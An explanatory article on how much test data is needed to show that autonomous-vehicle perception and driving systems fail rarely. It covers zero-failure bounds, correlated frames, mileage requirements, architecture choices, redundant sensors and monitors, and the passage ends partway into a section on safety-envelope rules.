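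## What a test set can and cannot prove

A pedestrian detector that has no failures on a test set probably still has a true failure rate above zero, even if the team has corrected its labels, separated its test recordings from its training recordings and filmed everything with the camera that the vehicle will carry. How high that rate could be depends on how many independent scenes the test set contains and how closely they match what the vehicle will encounter on the road.

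### No failures in *n* scenes

Let *p* be the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen scene. If the scenes are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a network's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 tests of *n* scenes would end without a failure. A test of 300 scenes with no failures therefore supports a limit of 1% on the failure rate. Supporting a limit of one failure per million scenes takes about three million scenes with no failures, or about 8,300 hours of driving at one scene every ten seconds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have a failure about every three hours.

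If the test turns up a few failures, the limit rises. For *k* failures it is μ<sub>k</sub>/*n*, where μ<sub>k</sub> is the expected number of failures at which seeing *k* or fewer has a probability of only 5%:

| Failures observed | Upper limit | Scenes needed to claim one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10.5 million |
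| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17.0 million |

The team has to choose the number of scenes in advance. If it plans for 3 million, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.7 million, a network exactly at the permitted failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Small tests also fail many good networks. A network with half the permitted failure rate passes the zero-failure test of 3 million scenes only 22% of the time, but it would pass a test of 17 million scenes with up to ten failures 77% of the time.

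If a team repairs the network after a failure, it has to start counting test scenes again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and retraining can change a network's response to any scene. Wrong labels can also make correct responses look like failures. If one scene in 10,000 is mislabeled, a test of 3 million scenes will produce about 300 apparent failures that someone has to check.

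### Frames are not independent trials

A detector that misses a pedestrian beside a hedge in one video frame will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. Suppose a test set has *n* frames in clips of *m* frames each, and the outcomes of any two frames in a clip have correlation *r*. The variance of the measured failure rate is then 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent frames, so the effective number of frames is

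$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, 100,000 frames in clips of 100 are equivalent to about 1,980 independent frames. If the detector makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 0.15%, about 50 times the 0.003% limit for 100,000 independent frames. Making each of the 1,000 clips ten times longer would raise the effective number only from 1,980 to 1,998. Adding new clips helps more, but this team would need about 1.5 million of them to claim a rate of one failure per million frames.

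If a test produces no failures, the team has no errors from which to estimate *r*. It could use the errors of an earlier version or treat each clip as a single trial. If none of the 1,000 clips contains a failure, the team can claim that at most 0.3% of similar clips would contain one, regardless of the correlation within each clip. The clips still have to be independent of one another, which is doubtful if many come from the same street on the same evening.

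### How far a vehicle would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to whole vehicles, counting miles where the detector team counts scenes. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. They made similar calculations for injuries and crashes, and for more demanding claims:

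| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, from a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

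The last claim would take 215 billion miles if the improvement in the fatality rate were only 5%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show through test driving alone that their vehicles are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They call even these figures optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives a figure of 844 million failure-free miles for a vehicle twice as safe as a human driver, partly because it doubles the result as a safety margin.

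When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a fleet with none would only just reach 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. The mileage is enough to compare more common outcomes, such as injury crashes, which Waymo's vehicles have much less often than human drivers.

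Waymo's total also combines miles from many software releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, and it uses other methods to judge each new release. The record is therefore stronger evidence about the service over several years than about the networks in the latest release.

### When the test set does not match the road

The 3/*n* limit applies to the mix of scenes in the test set. Suppose a team tests its detector on 100,000 independent scenes, 5% of them at night, for a taxi service that does half its driving at night. If the detector has no failures, the limit on its failure rate appears to be 0.003%. But the results from the 5,000 night scenes are compatible with a night-time failure rate of up to 0.06%, which would make the overall rate on the road 0.03%. Reweighting the results to match the service's driving reveals this tenfold difference,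 but the team can reduce it only by testing on more night scenes.

Reweighting cannot help at all with conditions that the test set lacks. If a share *u* of driving takes place in such conditions, the network could in principle fail on all of it. When the rest of the test set matches the road, the limit becomes

$$p_{\text{road}}\le(1-u)\,\frac{3}{n}+u$$

In the earlier example of a service with five conditions, fog at night made up 0.1% of driving. A test set without it cannot support a limit below one failure per 1,000 scenes, even if it contains a billion other images. A real detector would probably handle some of the foggy scenes, but the test provides no evidence of how many. If nobody has listed the missing conditions, Good–Turing estimation can estimate *u*. In the earlier example of this method, one scene in 2,500 was of an unseen type, so the limit could not fall below 400 failures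 per million scenes.

Reweighting requires knowing how often each condition occurs on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that these frequencies are hard to estimate and change as cities build new roads or dig up old ones.

Reweighting also works only if the test scenes within each condition resemble those on the road. If all the night scenes come from well-lit streets, giving them more weight doesn't show how the network performs on unlit ones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has a similar limitation. The company adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the company cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. The cities in the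 comparison get little snow, so reweighting cannot extend the result to snowy cities.

### From a missed frame to a hazard

The error rate per frame is a poor guide to how often a vehicle will endanger someone. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² as soon as a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it stops in about 14 metres. Its camera records ten frames a second, so if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame, the car travels another 1.4 metres before braking and still stops in time. If the detector misses the first five frames, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. If it misses the first ten, the speed at impact is about 37 km/h. The same ten misses would do little harm if the pedestrian were 60 metres away.

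Two detectors with the same miss rate per frame can differ greatly in how often they miss several frames in a row. Suppose each misses 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing five particular frames in a row is one in 100,000. If each of the second detector's misses has a 90% chance of leading to another, its chance is 6.6%.

A team can deal with this by testing encounters instead of frames. It might count an encounter as a failure if the detector misses a pedestrian within braking distance for more than 0.3 seconds. Counting each encounter once also removes the problem of correlated frames within a clip. But this still tests only the detector, and the vehicle may have another sensor or tracking software that bridges a short gap in detection. To find out which errors become hazards, the team has to run the whole driving system on the same encounters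 in a simulator or on a test track.

Another option is to give each object a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* according to how dangerous it would be to miss it. The safety-weighted miss rate is

$$M_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the detector missed object *i* and 0 otherwise. Imagine a test with 100 pedestrians within braking distance, each with a weight of 1, and 900 farther away, each with a weight of 0.05. Detector A misses 50 distant pedestrians and detector B misses 40 distant and 10 near ones. Both have an ordinary miss rate of 5%, but their weighted rates are 1.7% and 8.3%.

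Abrecht and colleagues note that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones, which is an argument for including severity in the weights. Choosing the weights still requires judgement, and the weighted score is not a probability that can be compared with a crash rate. Most of the weight in the example also falls on just 100 people, so the team should report the detector's number of near misses alongside the score.

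### Slices and separate test sets

A slice is a part of the test set that shares some property, such as all encounters with children at night. Testing by slice keeps good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones elsewhere, but each slice needs enough examples of its own. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people in a slice, a team needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Doing this for all 2,160 combinations in the earlier list of weather, light, road and pedestrian attributes would take about 648,000 encounters.

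Testing many slices also increases the chance that a bad one passes. If a detector's miss rate is right at the limit in each of 50 slices, two or three of them will pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such pass below 5%, the team needs about 690 encounters per slice instead of 300. The team could merge slices in which it expects similar performance, but this might hide a difference between them.

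Besides the random test set and the coverage set described earlier, a team can keep a third set for stress tests. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, independent sampling is not always the right choice, for example when engineers want to measure how one factor affects performance. The team should report the three results separately:

| Test set | How the team chooses scenes | What it can estimate |
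|---|---|---|
| Nominal | At random from the intended service | The overall failure rate |
| Rare | A fixed number for each rare condition | The failure rate in each of these conditions |
| Stress | Increasingly difficult versions, such as denser fog | Where performance becomes unacceptable |

Combining the three into one score would make the result depend mainly on how many scenes the team put in each set.

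The rare set is also useful for finding faults, though not always more so than ordinary driving. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches in a mathematical model with a single fault. To apply their formulas, suppose a team has 10,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, and the fault affects 1% of scenes of one type. If the team spreads its tests evenly across the types, that type gets 100 of them, and the chance of finding the fault is 63%. If the team instead tests 10,000 random scenes from ordinary driving, the chance is only 1% when the type makes up 0.01% of driving, but nearly 100% when it makes up 10%.

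A team cannot tell how much safer a vehicle has become from the number of faults it finds. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rarely triggered that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults might improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

### Ways to need less data

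Researchers have proposed several ways to support a claim of a low failure rate with fewer test scenes or miles. Each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

#### Prior knowledge

Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that a network almost never fails. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that its failure rate is just above the permitted limit *p*. After *n* scenes without a failure, the probability that the network is within the limit is about

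$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

The engineers' confidence reaches 95% after about 0.75/*p* scenes, a quarter of the 3/*p* that the test alone would require. If they are only 50% sure at the start, they need 2.9/*p* scenes, almost as many as with the test alone. The reduction depends on how well they can justify their initial confidence.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a cautious form of this method for vehicles. Engineers state only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. For the US fatality rate, the 90% example then requires about 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the same 69 million figure and examines how much of that record carries over to a new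 city or software version. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version.

A safety record from one setting can lose most of its value when there is moderate doubt about whether it applies to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which engineers are 90% sure that the new setting is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one. A team that retrains its network also can't assume that the new version is at least as good. It could test both versions on the same scenes, but it would need many scenes to rule out a new and rare weakness.

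#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road and then correcting for the difference. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of scene *x* on the road and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,z_i$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the network failed on scene *i*. Suppose all of a network's failures occur in a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving. A clean test on 3,000 scenes from this condition limits its failure rate there to 0.1%, and so limits the overall rate to one per million. The team has saved 99.9% of the three million scenes.

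The saving is valid only if the network never fails anywhere else. Networks often fail where engineers did not expect it, so a safer design also samples ordinary driving, which reduces the saving. The team must also know *P* and *Q*. If it thinks the dangerous condition makes up 0.1% of driving but the true share is 1%, its estimate is ten times too low.

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce millions of rare encounters, but the results apply to the road only if the network fails about as often in simulation as in real driving. Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical check, which a simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is probably within a chosen distance of the rate from real driving. In their invented example, the vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage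 points is about 83%, short of the required 95%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval covers only the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with a rate between about 1.8% and 5%, and more simulation would not narrow that range. For a claim of one failure per million scenes, the permitted difference would have to be smaller than one in a million, and checking it would take millions of real scenes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, small real samples will usually contain none. They want to combine the statistical check with evidence about how well the simulator's physical models work. They also warn that a simulator can match the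 overall failure rate while producing different failures from those on the road.

#### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, estimates the frequency of crashes from near misses. For every encounter, the team records the shortest time to collision, meaning how soon the vehicle would have hit the other road user if neither had changed course. It fits a curve to the shortest times and extends the curve to zero, which represents a crash. If a share *q* of encounters falls below a threshold of *u* seconds, the estimated crash probability is

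$$P(\text{crash})\approx q\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ describes the spread of the times below the threshold and ξ the shape of the tail. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 falls below 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.2 seconds. With ξ = 0.1, the formula gives 3.7 crashes per million encounters. With ξ = −0.1, it gives about one per billion. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish between the two.

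The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme cases of the same process that causes near misses. This is plausible for a planner that sometimes brakes a little late, but much less so for a detector that does not register a wheelchair user at all. The vehicle may then not brake, and this risk would not be evident from its ordinary near misses.

### Do generalisation bounds help?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on a network's error on new examples, calculated from its training data. In principle it could remove the need for a large test set. A simple version considers all *N* networks that the training procedure could have produced. For errors counted as 0 or 1 and *n* independent training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

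$$R(\theta)\le\hat R(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each has 2<sup>160,000,000</sup> possible settings, so ln *N* is about 111 million. With a million training images, the square-root term adds 7.4 to the training error. The bound is therefore above 700%, so it rules out no possible error rate. Reducing the added term to 1% would take about 550 billion images.

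Researchers have found tighter bounds on the error rate, for example by compressing a trained network into far fewer bits without changing its outputs much. Some of these bounds fall below 100% for real image classifiers, but they are still far higher than the error rates measured in ordinary tests, and far above one failure per million scenes. They also generally assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as scenes on the road, so they don't cover conditions missing from the training data. A separate test set gives a much lower limit because the team fixes the network before testing it, so the limit has to hold for only that one network. If the network makes no errors on a million independent test images, the team can put an upper limit of 0.0003% on its failure rate for images of the same kind.

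## How the choice of architecture changes what the data must show

If a driving system is a single network, showing that it fails at most once per million scenes takes about three million test scenes without a failure. Engineers can try to reduce this number by dividing the system into parts, adding a second channel, or checking the network's output while the vehicle drives. Each measure replaces some test data with an assumption about how the parts behave together, and the team then needs evidence for that assumption.

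Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish end-to-end systems that keep separate perception outputs, systems that do without them, and systems that build on vision-language models. Together with the older modular pipeline, that makes four designs:

| Design | What the data must cover | What engineers can test separately | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | The inputs of each part, with labels for each | Perception, prediction and planning | How later parts respond to errors in earlier ones |
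| End-to-end with intermediate outputs | Whole drives, plus labelled objects and lanes | The intermediate outputs | Whether the planned path depends on those outputs |
| End-to-end without them | Whole drives, in all combinations of visual conditions and traffic | Very little | Closed-loop results for each important combination |
| Vision-language model that plans a path | Whole drives, plus the rare situations it should understand | Its answers to questions about a scene | Whether the test scenes were in its pretraining data |

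### Modular pipelines

Testing parts separately saves data because the conditions that matter to one part may not matter to another. Suppose perception has to cope with 36 combinations of weather, light and occlusion, and planning with 50 traffic situations. Separate tests need 86 groups of cases, while testing every combination needs 1,800. At 300 clean encounters per group, enough for a limit of 1%, the totals are 25,800 and 540,000 encounters. This saving requires the planner to receive only a list of objects from perception, so that a pedestrian in fog and one in sunshine lead to the same plan once both are on the list.

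The team also has to say how good the list must be. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives a sample requirement that perception must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, take at most half a second, locate them to within half a metre, and miss no more than one in a billion. This is precise enough to test, but confirming the miss rate by testing alone would take about three billion independent encounters without a miss.

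Errors in perception also change how well the planner works. If perception fails in a share *q* of hazardous situations, and the planner fails with probability *a* when perception is right and *b* when it is wrong, the overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure})=(1-q)\,a+q\,b$$

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes values such as one in a million for *a* and one in a thousand for *b*. With these values, a perception failure in one hazard out of 10,000 raises the overall rate by 10%, but a failure in one out of 100 makes it eleven times as high. A planner test that uses perfectly labelled objects estimates only *a*. To estimate *b*, the team has to feed the planner the errors its own detector makes, such as dropping a pedestrian from its object list for five frames.

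A good score for one part of the driving system can also be misleading. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared detectors on nuScenes using both standard scores and a safety-oriented score. PGD and BEVFusion did well on the standard scores but less well on the safety-oriented one. A team that relied on the standard scores could therefore choose a detector that gives the planner worse input.

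### End-to-end systems

End-to-end training does not need boxes around objects, so engineers can use many more hours of driving, but each recording gives them less to test the system against. If the system fails to brake for a child, they cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the child or wrongly predicted the child's path. Fixing the first problem would require more images of children, while fixing the second would require more recordings of children crossing. Without a fixed interface between perception and planning, engineers also can't assume that a system that drives well in fog and at roundabouts will drive well at a foggy roundabout.

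Tests on recorded scenes do not fill this gap, because Naumann and colleagues found that lower open-loop error did not reliably mean better closed-loop driving. Evidence for such a system therefore has to come mostly from closed-loop tests.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, meaning that error signals pass through the entire model during training. Its parts exchange embeddings, whose content the model learns for itself, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Engineers can compare these outputs with labels, and the vehicle can use them to check a planned path.

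Such outputs can reveal that a pedestrian is missing from the list before the omission causes a crash. The planner also receives the embeddings, so the outputs do not fully describe its input. It might respond to a pedestrian who is not on the list, or fail to respond to one who is. Engineers can investigate this by altering the network's internal values, as Jeon and colleagues did with their planners.

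The onboard model also needs its own tests. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. A student may lose some of the teacher's ability in rare situations, where it has few examples to copy, so the teacher's test results may not hold for the student.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Tesla and Wayve, a British company, favour a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular system was much easier to debug, but that human values were very hard to put into code. For example, how much room to give a cyclist when a lorry is approaching is easier to show in recordings than to write as a rule. The article also reports Wayve's argument that its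 network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

The best data-related argument for end-to-end learning is that a hand-designed interface between perception and planning discards information, and testing the parts separately does not reveal the loss. If the interface has no field for where a pedestrian is looking, the perception system can pass every test and the planner will still not receive that information. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts this premise and told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

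Waymo's main argument against a pure end-to-end system is that safety is easier to prove when engineers know what each part of a system should do and can test it independently. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. The article gives no figures for this comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo promotes favour a company with a long head start, and that advances in AI could still offer a faster route.

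The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo notes that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and doesn't rule out separate modules. Wayve's diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. The argument for end-to-end training is strong, and Waymo itself has adopted it, but that doesn't weaken the case for keeping outputs that engineers can check. Keeping them means paying to label objects and lanes, at least for the test set.

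### Pretrained backbones

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces a planned path. Developers usually start with a backbone, a large network already trained on varied images and text, and train it further on driving data. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke shows a vision-language model answering whether a car may park in a spot on a Wednesday at 4 pm. A driving dataset would need many labelled signs to teach this. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear road. A Waymo car's sensors might show enough space to pass, but a model trained using Google's Gemini can suggest another route.

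This breadth could help with the long tail. But a vehicle that recognises a burning car must also judge its distance and stop in time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, lack sufficient spatial awareness. The company's vehicles therefore combine one with a faster network that processes camera, lidar and radar signals. The team still has to show that the slower model's output arrives in time and that the planner acts on it correctly.

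A developer who cannot inspect the pretraining data loses several of the checks described earlier. Counting scenes in the driving dataset no longer shows what the network has learned from. Withholding a type of situation, as Zheng and colleagues did, no longer shows how the network handles something new, because the backbone may have seen it. Images from public test sets may also be in the pretraining data, which would inflate the results. The safest remedy is to test on private recordings made after the backbone's training ended. These can still provide a valid failure rate because, if the scenes are new, the estimate doesn't depend on whether the network handles them through memory or generalisation.

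Sharing a backbone can also make different tools fail together. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving on one foundation model. If that model has never learned to recognise some kind of road user, the driver may hit one, the simulator may not generate any and the critic may not flag the collision. Incident reports and human reviewers provide evidence that does not depend on the shared model.

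### Two channels and correlated errors

Redundancy seems to reduce the data needed much more than dividing a system into parts does. If two channels each miss one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million. A team could support each channel's miss rate with a few thousand encounters without a miss, instead of testing the pair on three million.

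Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between misses. The probability that both channels miss is

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two channels that each miss one object in 1,000, this gives:

| Correlation | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
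| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

If the two channels' misses have a correlation of 0.1, the second channel misses about one in ten of the objects that the first misses. Adding the second channel therefore reduces misses about tenfold, rather than the thousandfold expected if the misses were independent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2022), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, applied the formula to fatal accidents. On their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of a perception system would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but at a correlation of 0.01 it rises to 37 billion. Measuring the correlation to show that it is low enough would, by their calculation, take about as much data as the direct test, because the evidence consists of the rare cases in which both channels fail.

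They also measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. For two networks trained on the same letters, the correlation was 0.71. Giving one network an extra layer or different starting values did not change this. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to 0.58, and on the photographs it fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Changing the data therefore reduced the correlation more than changing the design. But both halves came from the same collection, so any gap in the collection was probably in both. Some letters are also hard for any network to read.

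Gottschalk and colleagues then added a penalty for shared errors to the training loss. This could reduce the correlation to below 0.3, but at the strongest setting, average accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to 72%. Giving networks different views worked better. When each of five networks was given a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was below 0.3 even without the penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations they found would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten. These were simple classification tasks, so the figures may not apply to driving.

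### Do different sensors fail independently?

Cameras and lidar measure different things, which is a reason to expect their errors to be less correlated. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera detectors depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while lidar detectors depended more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes.

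Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The correlations below follow from their counts:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
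| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The sensors complement each other. The camera found and the lidar missed 16.8% of traffic cones, which return few lidar points, but only 2.9% of trucks. Still, both detectors missed the same objects far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One cause is distance, which makes objects harder for both to detect. Even within 10 metres, where the correlation was lowest, they jointly missed almost twice as many objects as independent detectors would have.

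These miss rates are much higher than a complete vehicle's. The researchers counted an object as missed if the detector's box overlapped it too little, and they judged single frames, without tracking. Both detectors had also learned from the same dataset, which may account for part of the correlation. If the correlation of 0.16 applied to two channels that each miss one object in 1,000, they would both miss about one object in 6,200, but the correlation could be quite different for such rare misses.

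Cao and colleagues did not test radar. Radar works in darkness and copes better with rain and fog than cameras and lidar do, so it should fail for different reasons. A team would still need to count how often it detects objects that the other two miss.

Berk and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic about testing redundant sensors. They modelled a system that fails when more than half of its sensors make an unacceptable error, and showed that test drives could establish its reliability if the errors are only weakly dependent. It is uncertain whether errors in real channels are that weakly dependent, and the counts from nuScenes suggest that a team should not assume they are.

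#### Redundant sensors without redundant processing

When one network combines the signals from three sensors, the sensors are not three independent channels, because the network may depend on one of them. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested networks that used lidar and cameras by removing all lidar points from their input. The networks then detected nothing, although the objects were visible in the camera images. When the researchers removed each object's lidar points with a probability of 50%, performance fell by about half. The networks had apparently learned to rely on lidar and use the cameras only as support. Newer networks may do better, but the team has to test each one with a sensor missing or impaired.

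Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that public datasets of difficult conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults, or combinations of them. A timing error between sensors, for example, can make accurate camera and lidar measurements disagree about where a car is. The researchers released 94 software routines that add faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. They illustrated the effect on sensor data but did not measure how much the faults worsened detection. A team could use the routines to impair two channels at once and count how often both fail, though it would still have to check that the artificial faults resemble real ones.

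Separate driving systems provide more diversity. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* compared three of them, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, on the same simulated traffic. Apollo was the most capable overall, but in one scene it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed its path. Autoware.Auto had tracked the cyclist earlier. The experiment had only 11 scenarios, all in clear weather, so it shows that one system can compensate for another's failure but not how often this happens.

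The vehicle also needs a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for both channels' false alarms. If it brakes only when both agree, it loses the protection the second channel was supposed to provide.

### Monitors that learn

Instead of a second channel, engineers can add a monitor that estimates when the network is likely to be wrong. One common method is an ensemble, in which several networks process the same input and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) used an ensemble to detect cars with lidar. After voting, the networks' detections matched most labelled cars on KITTI but fewer than half on nuScenes, where the networks had completed only about half of their planned training. Uncertainty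 is estimated only for the boxes that remain after voting, so it cannot reveal cars that have no box. The study concludes that its results are specific to these detectors and that a product needs tests on data from its own ODD.

Agreement between the networks is also weak evidence that they are right if they all learned from the same data. Gottschalk and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.71 on letters, which implies that such networks often make mistakes on the same inputs.

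A monitor can also learn from past failures. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict which of their two detectors would find an object. Its F1 score was 0.81 for objects that both missed, but only 0.45 for those that the camera alone found. The model used labelled information such as the object's class, which a vehicle does not have for an object it has missed. A simpler version that used only position and the density of lidar points improved the average precision of four detectors by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Without retraining, the full model's average F1 score on KITTI and Waymo data was about 10% lower than a retrained model's. Neither version used weather or light as an input, so neither could account for a detector becoming less reliable in the dark.

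Another approach is to add a detector that flags scenes unlike the training data. Suppose one scene in 2,500 is of an unseen type, as in the earlier example, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of ordinary scenes. If the car meets a new scene every ten seconds, the detector raises a false alarm about every three minutes, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours, it would have to flag no more than one ordinary scene in 3,600. The detector may also miss the most dangerous cases. If the network does not register a person in dark clothes at night, the detector may treat the scene as a familiar empty street and not flag it.

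All these monitors depend on data in much the same way as the networks they monitor. Engineers need examples of failures to train a monitor or set its alarm threshold, and failures are rare. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of a network's failures, a team must also test it on about 300 independent failures, and it must catch every one. If the network fails once in 100,000 scenes, collecting that many failures takes about 30 million scenes. The team can find failures faster by choosing difficult scenes, but the monitor may do better or worse on those failures than on the ones that happen in ordinary driving.

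### Rules that limit the planned motion

A rule-based safety envelope restricts what the vehicle may do, whatever path the network proposes. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, published a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

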